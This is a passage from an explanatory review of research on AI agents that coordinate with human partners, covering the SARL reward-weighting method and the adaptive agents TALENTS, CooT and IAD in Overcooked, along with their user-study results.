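β = 1 − ρ/µ.

With ρ = 0.3 and µ = 0.6, β is 0.5. If L is 0 and H is 100, the agent can expect 37.5 points, compared with 30 if it considers only its own reward or only the person's. The agent should be more selfish when its model is more accurate, and more generous when its interests agree more closely with the person's.

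The derivation is more of a rule of thumb than a proof. With the factor 1 − β/2, a wholly selfish agent's model is half as accurate as it was on the recordings. Shapira and Azaria chose one half because it seemed realistic. If the accuracy fell to zero instead, the best β in the example would be 0.25. A correlation between two scores also doesn't show how much the agent will gain by helping.

The researchers tested SARL with people in the cleaning game and in a game where two vehicles meet on a narrow road and one has to pull aside. The cleaning game had 412 players and the road game had 470. The two games are scored on different scales.

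| Game | Agent | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Maximises its own reward | −5.33 | −6.03 |
| Road | Equal weights (β = 0.5) | −2.35 | −4.09 |
| Road | SARL (β = 0.13) | 15.87 | 17.12 |
| Cleaning | Never helps | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Cleaning | Maximises its own reward | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Cleaning | Plans an efficient route | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Cleaning | SARL (β from 0.42 to 0.74) | 1.19 | 0.64 |

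SARL earned significantly more for itself than every other agent in both games (p < 0.01). In the cleaning game, the agent that maximised its own reward scored almost exactly the same as one that never helped, so it had probably learned to leave the work to the person. The game's human model was over 80 per cent accurate, but most of the people it had learned from had partners that at least moved around. SARL earned only slightly more than the lazy agents, but the people who played with it did much better.

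Some selfishness was still necessary, because with β = 0 the agent in the road game pulled aside and stayed there forever to avoid disturbing the person. The method also requires the designer to know the person's reward. Everyone played only once, so the study can't show whether people would start to take advantage of SARL after a week. At the workbench, giving weight to the person's reward makes the agent even more likely to clean up after her.

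### Agents that re-estimate their partner during play

An agent can also keep updating its model of a person while working with them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes such an agent, TALENTS, as does a shorter paper from the same project. A network first summarises the styles of simulated Overcooked players, much as Liang and colleagues' generator does, and a clustering algorithm sorts these summaries into types. The agent then trains with partners of every type and learns how to respond to each.

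When it meets a new partner, TALENTS starts with equal weights on all K types. After each of the partner's actions, it updates the weights in two steps:

1. Multiply each type's weight by the probability that the type gave to the action (raised to a power that sets the learning speed), and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
2. Replace each weight w by (1 − s) · w + s/K, where s is a small number.

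The first step identifies a partner who never changes, and the second keeps a little weight on every type in case the partner does change. Suppose there are two types, and type A gives each of the first 100 actions three times the probability that type B does. The partner then switches to B, and each new action is three times as probable under B as under A. Without the second step, the agent needs another 100 actions to return to even odds. With s = 0.05, B is the more probable type after three actions.

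In a simulated test, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the partner halfway through the game (*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*). A version of TALENTS without the second step did worse in the second half. They explain that it had become too confident about the first partner to recover.

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) does not use types. Its agent is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which takes a record of its last five games with a partner and predicts the best response to that partner. It learned from games that paired simulated players, who had different hidden preferences, with partners trained to suit them. When Wang and colleagues switched its simulated partner, CooT needed one to six games to recover, 3.67 on average. It performed worse when given more than five past games, which they attribute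 to outdated information.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, built an agent called IAD that chooses among five or six skills during the game. In training, it receives an extra reward for acting differently with each skill, because otherwise the skills tend to become the same. The agent can then switch skills if, for example, its partner walks round the kitchen in the other direction.

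All three agents have played Overcooked with real people.

| Agent | What it updates | People | Rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | Partner's type, after every action | 119 | Generated partners; a best response to a population | Significantly higher score than both |
| CooT | Its whole response, from the last five games | 36 | Two population-trained agents; an imitator | 63.5 points, against 40.5 to 53.0 |
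| IAD | Which skill to use, during each game | 24 | HiPT, an earlier agent with skills | 30 to 75 per cent more points, depending on the kitchen |

The first study is the strongest because it had the most participants and found significant differences in team score. People also found TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than the best response to a population. In Wang and colleagues' study, half of the participants chose CooT as the best of four partners. The imitator in that study copied the same best responses CooT had learned from, not recorded human play. None of the three studies included a clone-trained agent like Carroll and colleagues', so they can't show whether updating a human model works better than starting with a good one.

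### Identifying a partner and following one who learns

These studies also leave open how well the agents adapt to a person who changes. An agent may succeed because it quickly works out what kind of partner it has, even if she stays the same. It should remember all of a fixed partner's past actions, since they are equally informative, but it has to forget some of a learning partner's old actions because they can mislead it.

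Suppose the chance that a person turns left rises by one percentage point each round, and the agent estimates it by averaging her recent choices. An average over 40 rounds lags about 20 points behind the true chance. An average over five rounds lags by only about three points, but it is noisier. When her chance of turning left is near 50 per cent, random variation typically throws the five-round average off by about 22 points, compared with about eight for the 40-round average. The agent can't remove both errors by changing the number of rounds it averages, so it needs some theory of how she learns.

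IAD's training partners keep the same policy throughout a game, so the agent has learned to identify partners but has not trained with any that adapt during play. TALENTS can follow changes in a partner's behavior, but the version without this ability played only with simulated partners, so the human study can't show whether following changes helped. In Wang and colleagues' study, each person played eight games in a row with the same agent, long enough for each to learn the other's habits. Any improvement over those games could come from the person or the agent. A clear test would pair people with two versions of one agent, one that follows changes and one that doesn't, for many sessions and measure how much the people themselves changed.

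When both partners adapt, they can also fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent and a person are playing a game in which they have to make the same choice. The agent starts with *a* and the person with *b*, and each then copies the other's last choice. They swap choices every round and never match. If the agent had kept playing *a*, the person would have matched it in the second round. This may partly explain why people coped with a rigid agent in Overcooked, and it suggests that an agent should sometimes keep its behavior fixed and let the person adapt. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot does this by design when it keeps to the better way of doing the task.

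In the workbench example, even an agent that tracks the person's behaviour perfectly stays at 6.1 points. It learns that she now cleans only 2 per cent of the time, but it still cleans up every mess, because each one is worth cleaning once she has left it. To reach 8.1, it has to predict how she would behave if it had a different habit, and then leave the bench dirty often enough for her to believe that its habit has changed.
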